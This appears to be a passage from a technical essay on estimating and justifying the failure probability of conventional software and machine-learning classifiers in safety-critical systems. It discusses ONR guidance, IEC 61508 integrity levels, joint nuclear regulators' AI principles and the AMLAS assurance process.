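A 2023 guide from ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives inspectors figures for conventional software. Operators should normally claim a pfd no lower than about 0.3 for a computer-based system unless they can robustly justify a lower one, and the lowest justifiable figure for a single system is 0.0001. ONR highly recommends statistical testing and mentions about 46,000 failure-free tests to support a claim of 0.0001 at 99% confidence, but only alongside evidence of excellent production and independent checks. If a plant needs two diverse safety systems for its most important functions, at most one should use a computer. The guide also warns against combining several weak computer systems to claim a large reduction in risk.

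IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts functions that act on demand into four integrity levels. The lowest covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, and the highest covers 0.00001 to 0.0001. The image networks discussed earlier, with test errors of 2.35% and 8.5%, would fit only the lowest band. The standard also has requirements for how a system is built, but following its recommended practices doesn't establish the failure probability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still disagreed about what reliability those practices justify.

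Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the claim that methods for predicting random hardware failures can predict software failures. Their objection has some force when a program's reliability estimate is based on only a few failures. It is weaker for a classifier, whose errors are common enough to count and whose inputs arrive unpredictably.

Recent guidance on machine learning is much less specific about numbers. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), but is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of an AI system's safety.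 This seems too strong as a general statement, because a random labelled sample does bound the pmi of a frozen classifier under a known profile. But it is fair for systems that keep learning or encounter conditions that were not sampled, and for the very low probabilities that reactor protection requires.

The three regulators suggest getting reliability from the design around the AI component instead. Conventional software can limit the component's inputs and outputs to a safe range, and an independent system can handle the component's failures. This agrees with the fault-tree calculation, in which a better sonar check relaxed the requirement on the classifier. This approach still needs an estimate of the pmi, because an engineer who doesn't know how often the classifier fails cannot tell how reliable the independent system has to be.

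AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is the most detailed process for safety cases of this kind. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, apply it to an object detector for self-driving cars and report that it has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and the car industry. An earlier version by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, requires the claim about a model to concern safety requirements derived from the system's hazards, not the model's general performance. This matches how Dong and colleagues derive a bound.

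Picardi and colleagues also want a separate assurance team to keep its own test data from the developers and to look for rare and difficult cases. The error rate on deliberately difficult cases is not the pmi, so a safety case that needs a probability should include a second test set, drawn at random from operation.

*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) describes an extension of AMLAS to cover changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light, which the original AMLAS does not cover sufficiently. It defines a component as reliable if such changes leave its performance "reasonably unaffected". By that definition, a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time in every kind of weather could count as reliable. A safety case that uses the word should therefore also state the required pmi.
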